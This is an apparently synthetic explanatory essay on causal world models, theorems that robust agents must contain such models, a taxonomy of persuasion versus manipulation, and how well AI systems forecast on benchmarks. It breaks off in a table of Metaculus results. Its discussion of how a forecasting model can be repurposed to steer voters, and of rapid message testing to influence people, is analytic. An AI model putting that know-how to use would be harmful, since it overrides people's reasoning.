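# Causal world models in AI systems: accurate forecasting and large-scale manipulation

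## What is a causal world model, and how does it differ from a good predictor?

A causal world model is an internal model that lets an AI system predict how its environment will change, both when events take their usual course and when someone intervenes to change something. The idea combines two lines of research. Researchers who build agents (AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) use "world model" to mean whatever lets the system anticipate what comes next. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists have spent about a century working out when data can show that one thing causes another, and not just that the two occur together.

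A system with a good causal world model can forecast, for example, how likely violence is in a town next year. It can also estimate how an action would change that likelihood, such as how much it would fall if peacekeepers arrived. And it can search through many possible actions for one that leads to a result somebody wants. Governments and hospitals would welcome these abilities, but the same search can be used to find ways to get people to vote a certain way, buy something or adopt a belief. Can societies get the forecasts and the better decisions without also getting large-scale manipulation? To answer that, we first need to understand what a causal world model is and why a system can predict very well without one.

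### World models, loose and strict

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to models of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that generate observations and actions together. The paper's own definition is also broad, but it usefully distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which take an action as input and predict how the environment responds. A passive model trained on thousands of hours of traffic video might predict the next second of footage very well but give its users no way to ask what would happen if the driver braked.

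*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for any model that an agent is supposed to plan with. The model's predictions must hold together over many steps and respect the laws of the domain. They must also show "intervention sensitivity", which means that when someone edits the action or the premise, the predicted future should change stably and in a meaningful direction. A model can have some of these properties without the others. For example, it may produce coherent futures that ignore the action. A causal world model must go beyond intervention sensitivity and also get the size of the change right, because a prediction can move in a sensible direction and still be wrong by a factor of five.

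People are harder to model than a falling stone in one respect, because what they believe about the state of the world changes that state. Chu and colleagues call this reflexivity. For example, depositors who believe that a bank is failing can make it fail.

### Observing, intervening, imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about the world into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, illustrates them roughly like this:

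- Observing. A customer buys toothpaste. How likely is it that the same customer buys floss? In symbols this is P(y | x), the probability of y given that x has occurred.
- Intervening. What happens to sales if the shop doubles its price? In symbols, P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had.
- Imagining otherwise. Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he earn had he finished? This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl writes it P(y_x | x′, y′): the probability of y had X been x, given that x′ and y′ are what in fact occurred.

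A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. The shop's sales records may well include some high prices, but the shop had reasons for charging them, such as a shortage or a holiday, and those reasons also affected sales. The records alone therefore don't show how raising the price would affect sales. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from one level are almost always not enough to determine the answers at higher levels. More data of the same kind do not help, so an analyst has to add a different kind of data or an assumption about how the world works.

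Different ways of learning give access to different kinds of data. In 2018, Pearl placed the machine-learning systems of the day almost entirely at the level of observation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the three levels as seeing, doing and imagining. It also places ordinary pattern-learning at the level of seeing, but its example of doing is multi-armed bandits, programs that try out options and record the reward from each.

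Analysts usually write the assumptions down as a causal graph, which has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Leaving out an arrow asserts that no direct effect exists, so the missing arrows express much of the graph's content. To represent an intervention on a variable, an analyst deletes every arrow that points into it, sets its value by hand, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2025). The treatment effect is then the average outcome with the action minus the average outcome without it.

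Computing a counterfactual requires a causal graph and the equations that produce each variable from its causes and from background factors specific to the case. The analyst can then hold those background factors fixed, change one variable and recompute the rest. Wang and colleagues repeat an example that shows how much the effect of an intervention can differ from the counterfactual effect. A player is offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads and loses. Calling tails instead of heads doesn't change the chance of winning, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But this flip landed tails, so calling tails would have won, and the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

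### Peacekeepers and violence

An invented country shows the whole thing in numbers. It has 1,000 towns, and half of them are high-risk. The government sends peacekeepers to 80% of the high-risk towns and 20% of the low-risk ones. A year later the record looks like this:

| Towns | Number | Towns with violence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, with peacekeepers | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| High-risk, without | 100 | 60 | 60% |
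| Low-risk, with peacekeepers | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Low-risk, without | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Someone who looks only at whether a town had peacekeepers finds violence in 165 of 500 towns with them and in 100 of 500 without:

P(violence | peacekeepers) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%

P(violence | no peacekeepers) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 20%

Both figures are correct as predictions about towns under the present policy. An insurer who learned only that a town had peacekeepers should raise the premium. But the figures are badly wrong as a guide to policy, because peacekeepers went to towns where violence was already likely. This risk is a confounder, a common cause of the deployment and the violence.

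To find what peacekeepers do, the analyst keeps the violence rate within each risk group and weights the groups by their share of the whole country. Their share among the towns that happened to receive peacekeepers no longer matters, because under the intervention the government's habits no longer decide who gets them:

P(violence | do(peacekeepers)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%

P(violence | do(no peacekeepers)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 35%

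So sending peacekeepers everywhere would leave 22.5% of towns with violence, and sending none would leave 35%. The treatment effect is a fall of 12.5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a rise of 13. The fall is 20 points in high-risk towns and 5 in low-risk ones.

Finding the best action takes only one more step. Suppose the government has enough peacekeepers for 500 towns, and its present deployment leaves 26.5% of all towns with violence. Sending all of them to low-risk towns would raise that to 32.5%, while sending all of them to high-risk towns would lower it to 25%, the best the government can do with what it knows.

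These answers rest on three assumptions. The first is that risk is the only common cause of deployment and violence. The second, which statisticians call no interference, is that peacekeepers in one town don't push the fighting into the next. The third is that the mechanism stays the same under the policy. If covering 1,000 towns forces the army to send worse units, the 40% and the 5% no longer hold.

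The table alone cannot establish any of this, because a second country could have exactly the same figures for different reasons. In that country, the government picks towns by lottery, and the peacekeepers' arrival draws in armed groups. Four in five towns that receive peacekeepers become high-risk, against one in five of the others. Deployment now causes the risk, so the raw difference in violence between towns with and without peacekeepers is the effect of deployment. Sending peacekeepers everywhere would raise violence to 33%, and withdrawing them would cut it to 20%. The two countries have identical tables but need opposite policies. Knowing that officials assessed the risk before they sent the troops rules out the second explanation, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Pearl makes the same point that when a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, as this one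 does, no pattern in the observations could refute or support it.

### What an experiment leaves open

A randomised experiment would show which country this is. If officials in the first country tossed a coin to decide whether each high-risk town got peacekeepers, they would find violence in 60% of the towns without peacekeepers and 40% of the towns with them. Confounders would not explain the difference, because the coin alone would determine where the peacekeepers went.

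Now take one high-risk town that had no peacekeepers and did suffer violence. Would peacekeepers have prevented it? The experiment does not answer this, however large it is. No town can both have peacekeepers and lack them, so nobody ever sees the two outcomes side by side. Here are two ways that 100 high-risk towns could be made up, both consistent with the experiment:

| Type of town | Peacekeepers never provoke violence | Peacekeepers sometimes provoke it |
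|---|---|---|
| Violent either way | 40 | 0 |
| Violent only without peacekeepers | 20 | 60 |
| Violent only with peacekeepers | 0 | 40 |
| Peaceful either way | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 towns are violent without peacekeepers and 40 are violent with them. In the left column, peacekeepers would have prevented violence in 20 of the 60 violent towns, so the chance that they would have prevented it in our town is one third. In the right column, they would have prevented it in all 60, so the chance is one. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that these are the exact limits. The lower limit is (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60, and only a further assumption can narrow the range. For example, if peacekeepers never cause violence, the chance is exactly one third.

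In low-risk towns, peacekeepers lower the violence rate by only 5 percentage points. Yet if a low-risk town without peacekeepers suffered violence, the chance that they would have prevented it is at least one half, by the same formula: (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.10. Tian and Pearl note that courts use this kind of probability. Judges have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury, reasoning that the exposure was then more likely than not the cause. Without confounding, this rule is cautious, because the true probability can be well above the lower limit.

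Some scholars distrust counterfactuals altogether. The statistician Philip Dawid built a framework for causal reasoning that does without them. It works almost as well for choosing between policies, since a government needs only the 22.5% and the 35% to choose. But without counterfactuals it is harder to assign blame or credit, or to say how many individuals a message moved.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act after exposure to a message, among those who would not have acted without it. Suppose a campaign raises support for a measure from 40 to 46 out of every 100 people. The treatment effect is 6 points, but the persuasion rate is 10%, because the campaign won over 6 of the 60 people who would not otherwise have supported the measure. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and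 Lee, 2024) adds a reverse measure, the share of current supporters who are supporters because of the campaign. Here that is 6 out of 46, or 13%. Both percentages assume that the campaign drove nobody away. If it won over 20 people and repelled 14, the average effect would still be 6 points, but the persuasion rate would be 20 out of 60, or a third. When backlash is possible, the ratios calculated from an experiment are therefore only lower limits.

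### Scoring a forecaster

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

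Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. In the country with the peacekeepers, a forecaster who gives every town the national rate of 26.5% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.195. A second forecaster, who looks only at whether peacekeepers are present, gives 33% for towns with them and 20% for towns without. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.191, but would say that peacekeepers make things worse. A third, who also uses each town's risk, scores 0.161, which is a real improvement.

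Under a steady policy, even the best of these Brier scores is evidence only of good prediction, not of causal knowledge. Two analysts who share the full table but hold the two rival explanations of risk would give the same forecast for every town and earn the same 0.161, yet recommend opposite policies. Staying accurate while policies change is a harder test. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for a certain class of decision tasks, an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

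### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

When an intervention is meant to change a person, the means matter as well as the size of the effect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence on beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

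Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception, since someone can exploit a friend's guilt without saying anything false. Coercion is not a form of persuasion on this scheme, because it relies on incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. It is also done openly, whereas manipulation usually depends on concealment, although El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert.

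Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues instead include any output *likely* to have the relevant effects, whether or not they are intended. This seems the right choice for AI systems, because it would be very hard to test what a language model intends. The boundary is still blurry, since most real attempts to influence people mix legitimate and manipulative methods, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body.

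The harm can lie in the process or in the outcome. On this account, manipulation always carries some process harm because it overrides a person's ability to reason, whether or not anything bad follows. Other considerations may outweigh that harm without removing it. Rational persuasion carries no process harm but can still end badly. A parent persuaded by excellent arguments to give a child a nutritious meal may have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Personalisation, meaning adapting a message to what is known about its recipient, does little process harm by itself. For example, offering someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a holiday is good advice fitted to the person. But personalisation can also make manipulation more effective, as when someone uses the same sort of knowledge to pick out an anxious person and frighten them.

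A reader can find process harm in the transcript of a conversation, but measuring outcome harm requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the conversation. That comparison raises the same difficulties as the peacekeeper example, and for a single user it is a counterfactual question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two harms separately. It measures process harm by counting how often a model uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm by comparing the change in people's beliefs and behaviour after talking to the model with the change in a control group that read information cards. The outcome measure is a rough proxy, because it also counts changes of mind that came from sound argument and because researchers cannot ethically do participants serious harm. Measuring the two separately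 was still worthwhile, since the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

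## Must a capable AI system contain a causal model?

As long as a policy stays the same, a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score without knowing what causes what. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that, under certain conditions, AI systems that keep performing well when policies change or people give them new goals must have learned how their environment works. If real systems meet these conditions, someone with very different aims could also use a model built for harmless forecasting.

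The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem". Richens and Everitt point out that the "model" in its proof can be trivial, so the proof establishes much less than readers often take it to, namely that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. In 2024, they tried to prove this stronger claim with a theorem of their own.

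### Good decisions in a changed world

Regret is how far an agent's average payoff falls short of the best achievable average. If the best possible forecaster would predict 80% of cases correctly, a forecaster who predicts 77% correctly has a regret of 3 percentage points.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on its environment. Someone changes that environment by fixing a variable at some value, by shifting its value, or by choosing at random among several such changes. The agent is told what the change is but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor must judge which patients are at risk without experimenting on them.

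If the agent makes the best decision whatever the change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the payoff directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes. An agent with a small regret must have an approximate causal model. The possible error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Exceptions occur only in finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes an outcome's spread but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision, no decision will reveal that variable.

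### Finding the point where the decision switches

Finding the point at which a choice between two options flips can reveal exact probabilities.

In the earlier example of the invented country and its peacekeepers, a forecaster must call a town "violent" or "peaceful" a year ahead and earns one point for a correct call. The best call is therefore "violent" whenever the chance of violence is above 50%. An analyst who sees only the calls wants to know p, the chance of violence if the army sends peacekeepers everywhere. The analyst asks the forecaster about that policy and gets the call "peaceful", which shows only that p is below 50%.

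So the analyst describes a lottery. With probability q the army sends peacekeepers everywhere, and otherwise violence breaks out in every town. The forecaster knows q but not how the draw came out, and knows nothing else about the town. The chance of violence is now qp + (1 − q). When q is 1 the best call is "peaceful", and when q is 0 it is "violent". The switch comes where the chance is exactly 50%, which gives

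q = 0.5 / (1 − p), and so p = 1 − 0.5 / q.

The previous section described a second country with exactly the same records, where peacekeepers attract armed groups. The same lottery, run for both policies in both countries, gives these results:

| Policy in the lottery | First country: chance of violence | First country: call switches at q = | Second country: chance of violence | Second country: call switches at q = |
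|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeepers everywhere | 22.5% | 0.645 | 33% | 0.746 |
| Peacekeepers nowhere | 35% | 0.769 | 20% | 0.625 |

The switching points differ, so a forecaster who makes the best call in every such lottery must know which country this is. The analyst recovers the rest of the graph by working backwards from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, then to the causes of those. Richens and Everitt tested a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover causal structure from an agent's decisions when the payoff function is known.

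They also prove the converse, that anyone with the true causal model can work out the best decision after any of these changes. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Within the theorem's setting, learning to make robust decisions amounts to learning a causal model.

That setting excludes decisions that influence the payoff by changing the environment. It fits a forecaster nobody acts on, since predicting violence in a town then doesn't affect whether it occurs, but it leaves out most robots and policymakers. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed it. The newer result covers agents that change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

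### Agents that pursue long goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent can see the full state of its environment and has to achieve sequences of sub-goals. A cleaning robot, for example, might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, d, is measured relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with d = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

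The proof again looks for a switch. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often pulling a certain lever opens a door. The analyst offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most r times, or pull it 100 times and have the door open more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move. As r rises, the "at most" option gets easier, and if the door opens half the time, the best agent switches to it when r is around 50. A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂ recovered in this way, Richens and colleagues prove that

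|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. The error is also at most about 0.07 for an agent that sustains a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001.

The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If P is 0.01, an agent with d = 0.1 and n = 101 has an error bound of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Wars and bank runs are rare, so a generally competent agent may contain little information about them.

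An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal, yet nothing about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes can be inferred from its behaviour. To open a door in one step, the agent needs to know which lever works best, but not how often that lever works. Much the same is true of a program that picks whichever headline gets the most clicks.

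Real agents will rarely satisfy a worst-case guarantee over all goals, so Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which made the worst-case bound useless for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is very small.

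Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that may not see everything and may act randomly, provided that their failure rate is below one half. One odd consequence, which Cifuentes discusses, is that the result covers an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can do no better than move at random, and it needs knowledge only for its first move, when it decides which option to bet on. It could even achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result.

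A world model in this sense need not be a causal world model. Suppose a machine has several levers and two dials that always move together. An agent that knows how each lever moves the dials can plan for any goal it can reach with the levers, without knowing whether the left dial drives the right one or the reverse. Knowing which dial drives the other matters only when someone sets a dial by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

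### One model, any objective

The argument that forecasting systems are dual-use, meaning that they serve harmful ends as readily as good ones, rests on the converse that Richens and Everitt proved. A causal model that an agent learned for one objective can be used to find the best policy for any other objective over the same variables, with no new data.

In the peacekeeper example, the same table of four violence rates can be used to reduce violence or to increase it, by changing only the sign of the objective. A government that wants less violence sends its limited force to the high-risk towns, while an arms dealer who wants more violence, and who has bribed the general, sends the same force to the low-risk towns.

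Richens and Everitt present this generality mainly as good news, because it could explain how broad competence grows out of narrow training. Richens and colleagues also see a use for it in safety, since supervisors who can extract a model of the world from a capable agent can check the agent's plans against it, and the extracted model improves as the agent does. But anyone else who can question the agent could extract the model too. Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

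The phrase "over the same variables" limits the argument a good deal, because the theorem covers only variables that influence the original payoff. A system that forecasts violence in towns therefore need not model what frightens voters. An election forecaster is more worrying. To stay accurate however the campaigns change their advertising, it would have to model how advertising affects votes, and a campaign could use that model to choose its advertisements. Even then, the model would predict how interventions affect groups of voters. The theorem does not guarantee that it could also determine what would have changed a particular person's mind, which is a counterfactual question.

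The theorem also covers only what information a model contains, not how much computation it takes to use that information. A model may contain everything needed to find the best of a billion possible campaigns, but the search may still take too much computation to be practical.

### Do real systems meet the conditions?

Richens and Everitt's agent has to adapt to changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and it receives an exact description of each change. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that receiving such descriptions is unnatural, since real agents have to notice changes through their own senses. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting is easier for an agent that knows what has changed, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that any existing system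 is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

The 2025 theorem also fits human societies badly. It assumes a finite number of states, probabilities that never change, and a route from every state to every other. But people learn from what others do to them, which changes the probabilities, and a society cannot return to the state it was in before a war. The proof therefore does not apply to human societies, although this does not show that an agent could manage without a model. Richens and colleagues expect general competence to be harder to achieve in more realistic environments.

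Both theorems can also be read as limits on what training can achieve. If robust performance requires a causal model, and the training data cannot settle which causal model is right, no training method will produce robust performance from those data. Richens and Everitt make this point about their own result. A system that had seen only the records of the two countries could not learn which one it was in, so it would fail in one of them as soon as the policy changed. This reading may be the more relevant one for a system that learns about society mostly from records.

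A system that makes forecasts in a stable world need not learn a causal model to be accurate, as an experiment with simulated planets illustrates. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet, which a system that had learned Newton's mechanics should have picked up quickly. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions was a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that investigates the cause of the failure, notes that it occurred even with a model the size of GPT-2,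 OpenAI's language model from 2019, trained on 20 billion tokens (small units of data).

The theorems would suggest this result. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rules, which predate Newton's theory of gravity, would have predicted them all. Nothing in the training rewarded knowledge of forces. A heavy object passing through the solar system would have revealed that the transformer lacked this knowledge, but the transformer never had to deal with one.

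The Alignment Forum post raises a different objection, that "world model" is a misleading name for what Richens and Everitt recover. Their theorem shows that an analyst can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour by questioning it in the right way, but not that the agent uses such a model to make decisions. Similarly, an economist can work out a utility function from someone's consistent bets even if that person never computed one. Richens and colleagues accept this about their own theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but does not prove that the agent plans with it.

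This objection has limited force against the dual-use argument, because a model that outsiders can reconstruct is useful to them whether or not the agent uses it. The practical obstacle is reconstructing the model, which could require asking the agent a vast number of questions about hypothetical changes to the world, all of which it would have to answer well.

### Acting without a model

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent does not need an internal model. He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at it, act and look again. Richens and colleagues concede that much of the later evidence seems to favour Brooks, since developers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model.

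They answer that such agents still have a model somewhere in their policy if they are good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks. Developers can choose not to build a model, but any general agent they train will have learned the equivalent. Zhu takes a similar but more cautious view, that an agent can learn a policy without explicit world modelling, though acting well often requires it to capture the relevant dynamics implicitly.

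Researchers have also found traces of such models inside systems that nobody designed to have them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) mentions reports of internal "maps" in agents that learned to navigate. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But when Vafa and colleagues tested networks on Othello, they found that networks learning new tasks tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than the board itself. A network can evidently represent the state of its world without relying on that representation for everything it learns later.

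Brooks could also still be right about agents that can practise first, because both theorems cover only agents that must do well without practising in the new situation or on the new goal. Richens and colleagues write that where a good enough model can't be learned in advance, an agent will have to learn as it goes, and its progress will be limited by how fast it can interact with the world. That limit is severe for peacekeeping, where each trial takes a year and people die during it. It is much looser for a program that sends people messages. Such a program can send out thousands of variants, record the responses within minutes and send more of whatever worked, so it can influence people without a causal model of them.

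## How accurately do AI systems forecast real events?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts, on questions that resolve within a few months. They were clearly behind as recently as mid-2025. Critics have found weaknesses in the comparison, but these don't account for the whole result. The scores are much stronger evidence that these systems forecast accurately than that they know what causes what.

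### From a question to a probability

Cassi AI, a British startup, built the system that led the best-known public benchmark in July 2026. Take a question that the benchmark asked in 2025: will hostilities between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel between June and the end of September? In January 2026 Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described how Cassi's system handles a question like this:

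1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. Here it might ask how many soldiers have died so far and how often past clashes got that bad.
2. A search service retrieves current web pages.
3. A filter removes pages that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that version) read the rest and make their own forecasts.
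5. Another language model analyses their reasoning and settles on one probability.
6. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its answer with the market price. When the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, its market price implies a probability of about 36%. Some platforms combine their users' forecasts without using money, and researchers loosely call the result a market price too.

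Systems make several forecasts because any single run can miss a key article or use the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Averaging the forecasts helps even when nobody knows which run is right. Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. A single forecast of 75% scores 0.0625, which is 0.0225 lower. The difference is the same if the event doesn't happen, because it equals the variance of the two forecasts.

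Asking a language model to judge between the runs can be worse than averaging them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. When they had a model weigh up all the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did substantially worse than a simple average. They got better results by telling it to find points where the forecasts disagreed and run new searches to settle them.

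Some systems then recalibrate, which means correcting a consistent bias in the probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. Their remedy, Platt scaling, works on the odds, p / (1 − p). In its simplest form it raises the odds to a power a, which developers choose by checking what would have worked on past questions:

p′ / (1 − p′) = ( p / (1 − p) )^a

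With a = 2, 60% becomes 69% and 80% becomes 94%, while 50% stays the same. Cassi leaves this step out because it found that current models are already broadly calibrated.

Developers can also train a model on questions with known outcomes. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, and the Brier score determines its reward. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to good scores more likely. The events must have happened after the model's original training data ends, or the model may remember the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, startups also re-run their whole system on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time, to see which changes would have helped.

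It is unclear how much this machinery adds. xAI gave its Grok 4.20 model the question, search tools and a Python interpreter, and averaged eight forecasts. In January that simple method tied with Cassi's pipeline for second place, behind the superforecasters. In September a bot by Jeffrey Liang won a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang estimated having spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

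### ForecastBench

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the benchmark that Cassi led. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. The other half are market questions, which come from four forecasting platforms. One of these is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

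The superforecasters answered only one round of questions, in July 2024. ForecastBench (2025), a conference presentation, reports raw Brier scores from that round of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the general public's. Newer AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty.

On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's own squared error, so a score below zero beats the market. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have since resolved, and the market scored 0.100, which gives them an adjusted score of about −0.017. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together,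 using systems that took part in several rounds to link the rounds. The institute then adds a constant to make the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Always guessing 50% would score 0.25 and perfect forecasts would score 0, so GPT-4.5 was 60% of the way to a perfect score and the superforecasters were 68%. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd. If the trend continued, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028.

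AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May.

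A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that they have answered too few questions to reveal a difference. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts from the benchmark, gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' lead over the market. That interval is wider than the 0.020 by which superforecasters led GPT-4.5 overall in 2025, so the benchmark could easily miss a gap of that size on market questions. "Likely parity" is a fair description of the evidence, and the institute cautions that its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

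The leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √score). Epoch AI explains that 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. According to Dominus, Cassi stood at 76.6 on market questions on 10 August 2026, and the superforecasters stood at 75.6. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

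### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a comparison that doesn't depend on old forecasts. Each season, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the platform answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their answers so that the bots can't copy them. It compares the professionals with the combined forecasts of ten bots. Metaculus picks those bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection.

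On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that the professionals gave to it. Zero is a tie. At −20, the bots might give the true outcome 49% where the professionals gave it 60%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the seasons so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
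|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
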